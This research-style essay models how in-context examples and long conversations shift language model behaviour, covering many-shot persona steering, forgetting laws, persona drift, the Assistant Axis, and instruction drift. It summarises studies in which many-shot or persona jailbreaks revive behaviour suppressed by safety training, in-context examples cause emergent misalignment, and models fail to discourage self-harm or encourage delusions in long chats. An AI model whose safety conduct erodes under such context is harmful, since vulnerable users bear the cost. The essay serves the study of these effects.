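Zhang and colleagues' filter, which raised its probability distribution to the power λ, discounts in this way. So does recursive least squares, where the weight of the starting estimate shrinks by λ at each step together with the old data, as *SIFt-RLS* (2024) sets out. After N shots,

L = −4λ^N + 0.3(1 − λ^N)/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.9 this equals 3 − 7 × 0.9^N. It reaches zero when 0.9^N is 3/7, after about 8 shots, and levels off at 3, a probability of 95 percent. The crossover comes earlier than it would without forgetting because forgetting also shrinks the model's initial bias against the behaviour.

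Under another law, forgetting returns to the prior. Only the departure from the prior fades:

L ← −4 + λ(L + 4) + 0.3

The filter for the room with a thermostat behaved like this, since it moved its estimate back towards the usual temperature before each reading. Engineers have a family of such methods, stabilised forgetting, which *The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* (2018) traces to work by Kulhavý and Zarrop in 1993. The related method of exponential resetting, described in *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023), restores only the filter's original certainty when informative data stop, and leaves the estimate where it is. For stabilised forgetting the solution is

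L = −4 + 0.3(1 − λ^N)/(1 − λ)

With λ = 0.9, the evidence stays below 3 units, so L levels off at −1 and the probability of the persona's answer never exceeds 27 percent. With λ = 0.95, the evidence approaches 6 units, so L crosses zero after about 21 shots, when 0.95^N is 1/3, and levels off at 2, or 88 percent. Consistent examples can make the behaviour more likely than not only if the effective memory multiplied by the evidence per shot exceeds the prior's distance from zero. Here that requires a memory longer than 13.3 shots, or λ above 0.925.

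Power-law growth has no ceiling. If the first shot adds 0.3 units and α is 0.5, then

L = −4 + 0.3√N

which reaches zero at (4/0.3)², or about 178 shots, and keeps rising. The table gives the log odds under each law.

| Shots | Erases the prior, λ = 0.9 | Returns to the prior, λ = 0.9 | Returns to the prior, λ = 0.95 | Power law, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −3.2 |
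| 16 | 1.7 | −1.6 | −0.6 | −2.8 |
| 32 | 2.8 | −1.1 | 0.8 | −2.3 |
| 128 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| 512 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Sixteen shots are enough to identify the law that erases the prior. But in an experiment that stopped at 128 shots, the persona's answer would remain the less likely one under both the power law and the returning law with λ = 0.9. At 512 shots, the probability of the persona's answer would be 94 percent under the power law and still 27 percent under the returning law.

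### Experiments that could tell the laws apart

That comparison assumes that the experimenter knows how much evidence a shot carries. In practice this has to come from the fit, and then the two forgetting laws give the same curve. Both can be written as

L = ceiling − (ceiling − prior) × λ^N

so no number of identical shots can separate them.

The two forgetting laws predict different effects of neutral text. If forgetting erases the prior, 20 irrelevant messages at λ = 0.9 would raise the log odds from −4 to about −0.5, and the probability of a psychopathic answer from 2 to 38 percent, without any psychopathic examples. Developers would probably have noticed an effect that large, so this law is implausible for behaviour that training has suppressed, at least with such a short memory. If forgetting returns the model to its prior, neutral text would not change an unaffected model and would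 gradually restore an affected one.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues argue that steering changes the model's prior. If so, and if the prior's influence decays as examples accumulate, the effect of steering should decay with it. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, only 19 percent of the effect would remain after 16 shots. Their formula keeps the effect on log odds constant and fits well, which is evidence against such decay. However, steering might act directly on the answer instead of on a stored belief, in which case its effect would last even if the prior's influence decayed.

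Distinguishing forgetting from power-law growth requires the right values of N. The next table gives probabilities, in percent, for three curves with the same prior of 1.8 percent, all tuned to cross at 16 shots. The third curve applies the LMS rule directly to the probability, moving it 4.1 percent of the remaining distance to certainty at each shot.

| Shots | Power law in log odds, α = 0.5 | Forgetting in log odds, λ = 0.95 | LMS on the probability |
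|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 17 |
| 9 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| 16 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 32 | 84 | 85 | 75 |
| 64 | 98 | 95 | 93 |
| 128 | 99.9 | 96 | 99.6 |

All three rise smoothly from near zero to near one and would correlate highly with the same data. The most informative shot counts are therefore below 10 and above 64. At 128 shots, a model following the power law would give the opposite answer about once in 1,500 questions, compared with once in 24 for a model that forgets. But a model might also misread one question in 24 for reasons unrelated to memory, which would produce the same plateau.

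An experimenter could avoid this problem by giving a model many shots of a persona and then counting how many shots of the opposite behaviour bring it back to even odds. Under the forgetting law with a ceiling of 3 and λ = 0.9, it takes about 7 opposing shots, whether the model has first seen 50 shots of the persona or 500. Under the power law with c = 1 and α = 0.5, if the discount applies equally to old and new shots, it takes about 51 opposing shots after 100 and about 381 after 500. A long conversation would therefore make a model harder to correct under the power law, but under the forgetting law the difficulty would soon stop growing.

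### Bayesian scaling laws

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula with no diminishing returns. Suppose a model is deciding between a target task, under which the next example has probability p₁, and an alternative, under which it has probability p₀. If w is the model's belief in the target task, its prediction is

w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₀

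and the log odds of w after N identical examples are

b + K·N·ln(p₁/p₀)

where K is the efficiency of learning. The belief strengthens in a straight line, as in the persona law with α = 0, but the behaviour levels off at p₁. If p₁ is 0.9, the model gives the target answer 90 percent of the time at most, however certain it is of the task. A plateau in behaviour is therefore no proof that the model forgets.

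They first tested the formula on small networks trained from scratch on artificial text from five known sources. When they fitted the whole learning curve, its average error was 2.8 percent of the mean probability, about the same as for two power laws and a logistic curve. When they fitted only the first 5 percent of each curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula was the most accurate:

| Formula | Error when predicting the remaining 95 percent |
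|---|---|
| Bayesian | 4.9 percent |
| Power law | 6.2 percent |
| Logistic | 8.1 percent |
| Bounded power law | 11.4 percent |

Some of this advantage comes from a simplification in the table's Bayesian formula, which uses one shared value for several unknown probabilities. A version that fitted each probability separately had an error of 18.2 percent, the highest of all.

The four formulas had similar average errors, between 16.0 and 16.8 percent, on seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The tests included persona and safety questions, and showed that behaviour suppressed by safety training can return as the number of shots increases. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it, because other formulas fit equally well.

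The same caution applies to the persona law. One group assumes that evidence accumulates linearly and the other that accumulation slows down, yet both report good fits. Extrapolation is a more demanding test than goodness of fit. Neither group has reported the relevant comparison of forgetting, linear growth and power-law growth on real models.

### Whether evidence keeps accumulating

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, found independent evidence that learning slows. They trained small transformers on regression tasks and compared them with the best possible Bayesian predictor. The networks matched it at first, but often needed 1.5 times as many examples to reach high accuracy. This slowdown is mild. If the ideal learner needs 50 examples and the network needs 75, the equivalent α is about 0.09. With an α of 0.5, the network would need 2,500. Joo and Klabjan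 trained the networks on sequences of only 50 examples but tested them on up to 100, so the unfamiliar length may explain part of the slowdown.

With several hundred shots, pretrained models often get worse:

- In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), increasing the number of randomly chosen examples from 128 to 1,024 raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on one task, SMCalFlow, from 38 to 53 percent. On another, HellaSwag, it fell from 87 to 78 percent.
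- Four smaller models in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) improved at first, peaked and then declined, and performance dropped sharply beyond 900 examples even in larger models.
- Translation into languages with little training data stopped improving after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples and declined near the limit of the context window, according to *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026).

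None of the three memory laws predicts a decline when every example points the same way. A likely cause is the harm from length alone, which Du and colleagues measured. Training can reduce the problem. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that o3-mini's accuracy fell between 64 and 512 shots, while a model with extra training on many-shot prompts improved steadily from 8 to 1,024.

These studies measure accuracy, and a persona may be easier to sustain than a correct translation. Still, a test of the memory laws at 512 shots needs a control prompt of the same length, in which neutral text replaces all but a few of the persona examples. Otherwise, a plateau caused by length could be mistaken for forgetting.

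### Narrow examples with broad effects

The persona questions all have the same format, so a model could learn how to answer such questionnaires without changing its behaviour elsewhere. The third premise needs evidence from one subject to carry over to another, but curt answers about code may or may not affect an answer about cooking.

Some models do generalise in this way. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on bad behaviour, such as giving risky financial advice, makes a model's answers harmful on unrelated subjects. Afonin and colleagues (2026) found that examples in the context can have the same effect without that training, and they explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context.

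Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, examined which features of the context matter. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of harmful advice either as examples of an assistant's answers or as documents to consult. They then asked it 35 unrelated questions on subjects such as wishes, philosophy and creative writing. After examples of bad financial advice, 28.6 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1 percent after the documents. For dangerous sports advice, the figures were 31.4 and 1.4 percent.

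The financial result amounts to a difference of 3.6 in log odds, or about 0.45 per example if the examples contribute equally. But the rate rose on only 21 of the 35 questions after the examples. If a single estimate of character governed every answer, the change would have been more uniform.

The difference between examples and documents makes sense if the model is estimating how the Assistant behaves, because an assistant's answer is evidence about the Assistant, while a document containing bad advice is evidence about its author. However, the prompt had to present the examples explicitly as a pattern to follow. A related experiment placed the harmful answers in genuine conversation histories, but human checks of sampled outputs found no misaligned replies when the last message did not ask the model to continue in the same manner. Bad examples in an ordinary chat may therefore influence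 the model much less than the same examples in a prompt with explicit framing.

The effect also varied between models. Grok 4.1 showed smaller differences of 11 to 13 percentage points, and several other leading and open models showed none. Any gain for this kind of evidence would have to be measured separately for each model and each type of context.

### Movement inside the network

A persona that spreads across subjects should leave a trace in the model's activations. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors to look for such traces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes these as steering vectors computed automatically from a plain-language description of a trait. Researchers can also use them to monitor a model by measuring how far its activations have moved in a vector's direction. Chen and colleagues did this for changes caused by prompts, including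 many-shot prompts.

If the log-odds law is right, this movement should grow as N^(1−α) and should predict the crossover before the answers change. But the activations also move for other reasons. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) found that, in a task about paths through a network of points, activations shift in a consistent direction as shots increase. That direction was nearly at right angles to the part of the activations that represents the network, so the shift seems to reflect the presence of examples more than their content. A persona study therefore needs a control with the same number of examples of neutral behaviour.

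The direction that represents a persona may depend on the context. When Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues recomputed their steering vector for psychopathy with examples already in the prompt, its similarity to the original vector dropped abruptly after one example. A monitor built from prompts without examples could therefore underestimate a change that happens in a long context.

### Copying and contrary examples

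A model can follow a pattern without inferring anything about its source. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) applied a version of the same law to the question of whether models make such inferences. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words produced by random walks on two networks, a grid and a ring, and varied the share of text from each. As the share from the ring rose, the model needed a longer context before it predicted the grid's connections. They see this as a sign of competing beliefs, but a model that only copied earlier word pairs would also need more text if less of it came from the grid.

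Their intervention is more persuasive. When they added the average difference between grid and ring activations to the model's activations on a ring context, its predictions moved 45 percent of the way towards the grid. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses both copying and a representation of the whole network. The persona experiment balances "yes" and "no" answers, which rules out the simplest copying, but a model could still look up the most similar statement in the context and repeat its answer.

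Examples can also have the opposite effect to the one the law predicts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model that had picked up a habit of wrongly rebutting users. As expected, the model rebutted more often when the context contained examples of rebuttals than when it contained examples of correct behaviour. But it rebutted less often with examples of either kind than with none, and less often after ten examples of rebuttals than after one example of a correct reply. The paper suggests that the model learned the habit in conversations without earlier context, so any context weakens it. In terms of the law, the first shot can change the prior as well as add evidence.

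### Averages and uniform evidence

The persona law describes averages over 100 sequences, and Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues note that it fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. Averaging can itself create diminishing returns. Suppose the log odds for every question start at −4 and rise in a straight line, by 0.5 per shot for half the questions and by 0.05 for the other half. The average probability is 26 percent after 8 shots, 54 percent after 32 and 96 percent after 128. The log odds of this average rise by 3.0 in the first 8 shots but by only 1.2 in the next 24. A fit to the average would find a substantial α even though no individual question slows down. Fitting each question separately would show whether the slowdown is real.

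The main tests also used binary answers and models that are small by current standards. A "yes" to a questionnaire item is a much simpler behaviour than a change of tone over several paragraphs. The result for the 70-billion-parameter Llama suggests that larger models may need fewer examples, but one larger model isn't enough to establish a trend.

The most artificial feature of many-shot steering is that every shot supports the same persona. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary prose by asking a model after each sentence how happy or sad a story was. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered when he rescued the creatures trapped there. They report that the amount of evidence varies enormously with the text, which makes its accumulation hard to model directly. These ratings concern a story rather than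 the model's own conduct, but messages in a chat provide equally uneven evidence.

For such a conversation, c·N^(1−α) has to become a sum in which each message contributes its own amount of evidence. If a researcher estimates those amounts from the conversation the law is meant to explain, the law will fit almost any course of behaviour. A fair test would measure each message's effect separately, in a short context, and then use those values to predict the model's behaviour when the messages arrive in sequence.

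## Persona drift as accumulated change or response to the latest message

Language models can answer the same question differently after a long conversation, so the latest message can't be the only influence on their behaviour. How long earlier messages keep their influence is much less certain. In the best-known measurements of persona drift, the users' messages changed along with the model's behaviour, so a model with almost no memory could have produced similar results.

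### When the subject returns to normal

Suppose a user writes fourteen messages about her grief, and the model's replies move steadily away from the Assistant's usual manner. She then asks how to turn a spreadsheet into a CSV file. If the model has been accumulating evidence about the character it is playing, one practical question will correct only part of the drift. If the model responds only to the latest message, the drift came from her messages becoming more emotional, and it should disappear as soon as she asks about the spreadsheet.

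Both accounts fit the LMS rule with different gains. Let d be the model's distance from its usual behaviour, and x the distance at which it would settle if every message were like the latest one. After each message,

d ← d + μ(x − d)

The latest-message account corresponds to a gain μ of 1, and the accumulation account corresponds to a low gain. For spreadsheet questions x is 0, so each question multiplies the remaining drift by 1 − μ. The table shows the percentage of the drift that remains. The last row is for a model that weights all the messages so far equally.

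| Model | After 1 question | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain of 0.5 | 50 | 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Gain of 0.1 | 90 | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| Equal weights | 93 | 74 | 58 | 41 |

The third premise, that a model estimates behavioural dispositions from its context, needs a gain well below 1 to explain gradual drift.

*Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) takes a more extreme position than any in the table. It argues that drift can slow but never reverse unless someone clears the context, because the text from before a correction stays there and keeps influencing later replies. This doesn't follow if the model works like a filter, which can discount earlier text that is still in the context.

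### The Assistant Axis

To measure drift inside a model, Lu and colleagues looked for a direction in its activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used another model to help write 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently. The models answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, which produced 1,200 replies per role.

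The researchers used a judging model to discard replies that didn't fit the role. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get one vector per role, and did the same for replies that each model gave as its ordinary self. The Assistant Axis is the ordinary vector minus the average of the vectors for roles that the model fully adopted. A reply's position is its average activation projected onto this axis.

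Two checks suggest that the axis captures something real. First, the researchers found nearly the same direction when they searched for the main direction of variation among the roles without specifying which end was the Assistant. Second, adding the axis to a model's activations changed its behaviour. Models pushed away from the Assistant end more readily claimed to be someone else, and Qwen invented a birthplace and years of work experience. Models gave fewer harmful answers when pushed towards the Assistant end and tested with jailbreaks, which tried to get round their safety training by assigning them a harmful persona.

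Lu and colleagues then had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play users in four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like conversation and philosophical discussion about AI. Each domain had five user characters with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models under test, which had no system prompt, stayed close to the Assistant end in coding and writing but moved far from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user. However, *ContextEcho* (2026) reports persona drift in some models during much longer coding sessions.

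The falling curves could come from accumulated change or from the simulated user escalating. Someone who mentions a bad week in the first message may describe despair in the tenth, and even a model with no memory of earlier messages would respond differently to each. *Model vs. User* (2026) has the same ambiguity. Every conversation in the study opened with a fixed user message, and the models expressed a value strongly in their first reply and more mildly later, in the direction the user was pushing. The change might reflect accumulated pressure, or the later replies might differ because they answered different messages.

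A reply's topic may also affect its position on the axis. The researchers built the axis from answers to the same questions in every role, so the effect of topic largely cancels out of the axis itself. Comparisons between a reply about grief and a reply about code have no such control, so part of the gap between domains may come from topic rather than persona.

### Predicting the position and the change

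Lu and colleagues also examined which messages shift a model's position. They converted about 15,000 user messages for each model into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and used regression to predict the position of the next reply. The embedding of the latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in that position, but only 10 percent of the variance in the change from the previous reply.

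Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant end. The models moved away when users expressed distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed them to describe their own inner workings or experience.

At first sight, these numbers suggest a short memory. A filter with a gain of 0.1 moves a tenth of the way towards each new message. If successive messages are unrelated, the latest message in a long conversation would explain 95 percent of the variance in the change in position, but only 19 percent of the variance in the position itself, which depends on many earlier messages. Lu and colleagues found instead that the latest message predicts the position far better than the change.

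But successive messages in a conversation are related. A user who has just described a panic attack will probably write about something similar next, partly because of how the model replied. The calculation below therefore adds an autoregressive coefficient, ρ, which is the fraction of a message's pull that carries over to the next. It also adds random variation to the model's replies.

| Case | R² for position | R² for change |
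|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' measurements | 0.53–0.77 | 0.10 |
| Gain of 1, unrelated messages, no random variation | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gain of 0.1, unrelated messages, no random variation | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Gain of 1, ρ = 0.56, substantial random variation | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Gain of 0.1, ρ = 0.95, slight random variation | 0.70 | 0.10 |

A drift model with no memory and one with an effective memory of ten messages can both match the measurements. The ten-message model matches only if the messages' effect on the persona hardly changes from turn to turn. That is plausible here because the sample mixes conversations that stay on coding with others that stay on therapy. We can tell from a single message which kind of conversation it came from, and so roughly where the persona has settled, even if it responds slowly.

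Lu and colleagues note that each user message depends on the conversation before it. A regression on both the latest message and the model's previous position would narrow the possibilities. It still couldn't establish whether drift accumulates or responds to the latest message, because it would attribute to the previous position any effect of the user's mood that the message embedding misses.

### Recovery in two kinds of conversation

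One of Lu and colleagues' case studies resembles the spreadsheet example. The user's opening message assigned Qwen the role of a broker of inside information, and Qwen's position dropped far from the Assistant end. Later questions about the broker's background lowered the position further, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, raised it. After enough explanations, the position returned to the Assistant's normal range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

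This recovery contradicts the claim that drift can't reverse while the old text remains. The recovery was gradual, which suggests a gain below 1, since a pure response to the latest message would have ended the drift at the first explanation. However, the questions varied in how strongly they invited role-play, and this was a single conversation whose opening instruction stayed in the context throughout. Half of the runs still gave the harmful answer after the activations returned to normal, so the behaviour didn't fully recover.

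*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions between real users and a voice assistant for older adults, and counted drift whenever the assistant departed from its care task. The 214 drift episodes covered 455 of the assistant's 4,338 turns, an average of about two turns each. If each turn had drifted independently at the overall rate, the average would have been 1.1 turns. Drift therefore persisted a little but usually ended quickly, whereas a filter with a gain of 0.1 needs about seven turns to lose half of its drift.

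In most types of session, drift was also rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle. In sessions on physical wellness, it rose from 3 percent of the assistant's turns in the first tenth to 38 percent about two thirds of the way through. An estimate that updates slowly could produce this rise, but so could a session plan that reaches its harder activities late. The short episodes are also only indirect evidence about personas, because departing from a task differs from adopting another character.

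### Swapping the final message

An experimenter could separate the two accounts by swapping the last messages of two conversations. One history would contain fourteen turns about grief and the other fourteen turns about spreadsheets, with the same number of tokens. Each history would be paired with both a final message about grief and a final question about spreadsheets, giving four combinations.

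If the grief conversation drifts to 100 and the spreadsheet conversation stays at 0, the two accounts make opposite predictions for the mixed cases:

| History | Final message | Gain of 1 | Gain of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | Spreadsheets | 0 | 90 |
| Spreadsheets | Grief | 100 | 10 |

The final messages have to make sense after either history, so they can't refer to anything the user said earlier. The two histories need to be the same length because length alone can change a model's answers. The researchers would also need several replies to each prompt, and judges who see only the final exchange.

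Inserting one, five or ten ordinary questions before the final message would then show how fast the history's influence fades. As with the coin flips, a steady proportional decline would suggest a constant gain, while a sudden return to normal would suggest a detected change.

Some carry-over is desirable. A model that stays gentle when a grieving user asks about spreadsheets may be responding well to what it knows about her. The test should therefore include behaviour that ought to stay the same after either history, such as pointing out a bug or refusing a dangerous request.

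Lu and colleagues ran a two-turn experiment with part of this design. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, and followed each with the same 440 harmful requests. The model answered the harmful requests more often when its first reply lay further from the Assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Since the requests were the same, the difference came from the earlier context. But that context included a system prompt assigning the role, which still applied in the second turn, so the experiment shows that models keep following an instruction and does not show that they accumulate evidence from conversation.

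### Repeating the previous kind of answer

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's last answer affects its next one. The study used conversations made of questions that test for refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and hallucination (stating falsehoods). Neighbouring questions covered similar subjects. Three open models were more likely to refuse a harmful request if they had refused the previous one than if they had answered it, by 57 percentage points on one set of requests and 59 on another.

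Much of this persistence could come from the questions, because even a model with no memory tends to respond the same way to two similar requests. Simhi and colleagues therefore also compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same question after different kinds of previous answer. The effect was 17 and 5 points for refusals, 20 and 13 points for sycophancy, and about 3 points for hallucination. The refusal effects are smaller than the earlier figures, although the comparison is rough because the earlier figures are averages over three models. This suggests that similar questions account for most of the apparent persistence in refusals, and that the history has a smaller effect.

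This remaining effect seems to fade quickly. In the main experiment, answers from two or three turns back had much less influence than the answer one turn back, though their influence stayed above zero. The effect also largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the questions so that the subject kept changing. They conclude that the effect depends on a coherent context. But shuffling also removes the similarity between neighbouring questions, which would have reduced the effect even if the model's memory had worked as before.

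*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found a related effect in conversations where the model has to give a final answer. In most cases, that answer closely resembled the model's previous response, whether the preceding conversation was good or misleading. Reusing the last reply requires memory of only one turn and no estimate of a persona.

### Belief change after discussion and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question before and after giving them a conversation or a text, so any systematic change in the answers must come from the context.

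In the conversations, pairs of models from different developers debated 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns. Each model chose between two opposing statements before and after the debate. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had changed its choice in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 percent. GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7 percent when the other model set out to persuade it with facts and data.

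The researchers deliberately chose cases on which the two models disagreed, so these percentages don't describe opinions in general. Some of those cases may have been close calls that a model would answer differently if asked again. A model that changes its answer after a good argument isn't necessarily malfunctioning.

The researchers also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. Stated beliefs shifted early and then changed little, but the actions the models chose, such as whether to approve an application, kept shifting as the conversation grew. The early plateau in beliefs fits a filter with a high gain, but it also fits a model that is persuaded by the first argument and unaffected by its repetition. A single gain can't describe both the beliefs and the actions.

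In the reading test, the models answered 51 political questions before and after reading works of up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated positions and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent. When the models researched the same subjects on the web instead, Grok 4 changed 10.8 percent and GPT-5 changed 1.7 percent. The researchers attribute the difference partly to research agents collecting short excerpts and summaries rather than whole texts.

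GPT-5's answers became more conservative by a net 7.2 percentage points after it read conservative works, and more progressive by a net 1.4 points after it read progressive works. Both shifts are well below the 13.5 percent of answers that changed, so some answers moved away from the text's position, and those changes may have been random. The net shift is therefore better evidence of the text's influence than the total share of answers that changed.

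Longer extracts had mixed effects. With two conservative books, the shift generally grew as the extract lengthened from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, as it would if evidence accumulated slowly. With two progressive books, the shift came early or not at all.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether the shift came from specific facts. Hiding the 10 to 200 sentences most relevant to each political question didn't consistently reduce the shift. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 83 to 90 percent of its answers on a selected set of questions. Geng and colleagues conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than specific information. But when Grok 4 read only the relevant sentences from these texts, it changed 77 to 90 percent of its answers. Either part of the text alone was nearly enough to produce the full shift, which suggests that the books repeat the same message throughout.

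The second round of questions came directly after the debate or the text, so these results don't show how long the influence lasts. An 80,000-word book could have its effect mainly through its last chapter. Geng and colleagues list persistence and decay as open questions. Researchers could measure both by inserting ordinary tasks before the second round.

### Instruction drift and attention decay

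An influential early experiment also kept the final message constant. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama-2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, for example to always answer in French or always answer with joy. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the other chatbot's message with a fixed test question, and checked whether the reply followed the system prompt.

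Over 200 conversations, the replies followed the prompt less and less as the rounds went by. The test question was always the same, so a change in the final message can't explain the decline. The earlier conversation must have weakened the prompt's effect.

To examine their hypothesis of attention decay, Li and colleagues tracked the share of one attention head's weight that went to the system prompt in a smaller Llama model. The share stayed nearly constant while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. Simple dilution doesn't explain this pattern, because if attention were spread evenly over all the text, the share would fall steadily with every token, including the chatbot's own. Li and colleagues explain the pattern mathematically using a simplified transformer, in which the chatbot's own words stay within the range of directions its activations already cover, while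 the other party's words add new ones.

They said this showed only that attention decay and instruction drift occur together. To partly test whether the decay causes the drift, they developed split-softmax, which increases the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. Split-softmax made the chatbot follow its instructions better. When both methods reduced general knowledge by the same amount, it did at least as well as repeating the system prompt, though repetition worked better late in the conversation.

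So attention to the prompt affects how well the model follows it, but the decay of that attention may not cause the drift, since strengthening an instruction could offset drift from any source. Another of Li and colleagues' results is hard to explain by attention decay alone. The chatbot gradually began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen and could only infer from the partner's messages. If the system prompt were only fading, the chatbot would return to its default manner. We would expect it to adopt its partner's manner if it treated the partner's messages as evidence of how to write.

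Later work has confirmed the drift more clearly than the explanation for it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports that Robinette and colleagues (2026) found that compliance falls with conversation length in several model architectures, and proposed a separate attention pathway for instructions. Patel and colleagues (2026) argue that attention has no mechanism for increasing focus on a task as competing text builds up. Their account emphasises interference from other content rather than the age of the prompt. An experiment could test whether length or content matters more by comparing equally long conversations in which the partner's style is either neutral or opposed to the instruction.

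### Hundreds of earlier messages

The strongest evidence for a long memory comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which collected transcripts from 18 users who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to their chatbot use. The study replayed stretches of about 20 messages to newer models and scored each model's reply to every user message. It never fed these replies back into the conversation, so all the models saw the same history.

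The researchers then added earlier messages from the same conversation and left the final stretch unchanged. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 percent of the time when a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 percent. The model also encouraged delusions more often.

A short memory can't explain this. With a λ of 0.9 per message, the latest 20 messages would carry 88 percent of the total weight, and messages more than 100 back would together carry about 0.003 percent. If the model is forgetting exponentially, its effective memory must be far longer than ten messages.

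GPT-5.4 might have imitated the many bad replies in the added messages, which came from the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues therefore separated the effect of depth from the effect of how often the same behaviour appeared in earlier replies. Every 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and of expressing attachment to the user by about 6. They lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points and had no clear effect on sycophancy or on helping with harm.

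These estimates can't separate the effect of the old messages' content from the effect of their length. That would require a control with unrelated messages of equal length. Old text can also change the meaning of the latest message without changing the model's persona. Moore and colleagues found that one Qwen model's written reasoning often justified harmful replies on the grounds that the conversation was fiction or role-play. If a model misreads a real cry for help as part of a story that began 300 messages earlier, the error comes from looking up a fact in the context rather than from an accumulated change in disposition.

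*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits a filter-like formula to conversations of this kind. Each earlier message changes the log odds that the next one will endorse a delusion, and this influence decays exponentially. The fit estimates separate strengths and decay rates for the user's influence on the chatbot and the chatbot's influence on itself. This is a natural way to estimate an effective memory, but recorded conversations have the same weakness as Lu and colleagues' regression, because a user who keeps returning to one delusion can make a short memory look long.

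### Which findings need memory

The evidence divides according to whether researchers held the final message constant. Where they did, the results can't be explained without memory of earlier messages. This applies to instruction drift, the shifts after debate and reading, Llama's answers to repeated questions, and the replayed transcripts. These results rule out a gain of exactly 1, but the memory they imply ranges from a turn or two in Simhi and colleagues' conversations to hundreds of messages in Moore and colleagues', so no single λ fits them all.

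A changing input is enough to explain most of the short episodes in the care sessions and the differences between Lu and colleagues' four domains. The gradual decline during therapy-like conversations, the regression results, and the fading values in *Model vs. User* fit both accounts.

Evidence from ordinary conversation therefore only partly supports the third premise. Context changes dispositions, and its effect can outlast the latest message. For a model to act as a filter, that effect must also shrink at a steady rate when the conversation turns to something else. Running the swap test with ordinary questions inserted before the final message would measure this directly.

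## Drift in traits that the context does not test

An adaptive filter can correct an error only if the error affects its predictions. When the predictions no longer depend on some part of the estimate, that part can drift far from the truth while the predictions stay accurate. A chatbot's manner might drift in the same way during a long coding session, because debugging gives it few occasions to talk about itself. Models do answer personal questions differently after such sessions. But most of the difference between the effects of real sessions and meaningless text appears early and doesn't grow, and imitation of the transcript's style explains it better than a lack of evidence about the chatbot's manner does.

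### Two appliances on one switch

Suppose a heater and a fan share a switch, and each uses 1 kilowatt. An LMS filter estimates the consumption of each, but the meter shows only the total. Both inputs always equal 1, so every correction changes both estimates by the same amount. The estimates soon add up to the correct total of 2, but the filter can't determine the split, because estimates of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the readings as well as 1 and 1.

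Suppose the gain is 0.1 and rounding adds 0.001 kilowatts to the heater's estimate at every reading. The corrections hold the predicted total at 2.005 by lowering both estimates by 0.0005 per reading. With the rounding included, the heater's estimate rises by 0.0005 per reading while the fan's falls by the same amount. After 10,000 readings they are about 6 and −4 kilowatts. The predicted total is still almost correct, but if someone runs the heater alone, the filter predicts 6 kilowatts and the meter shows 1.

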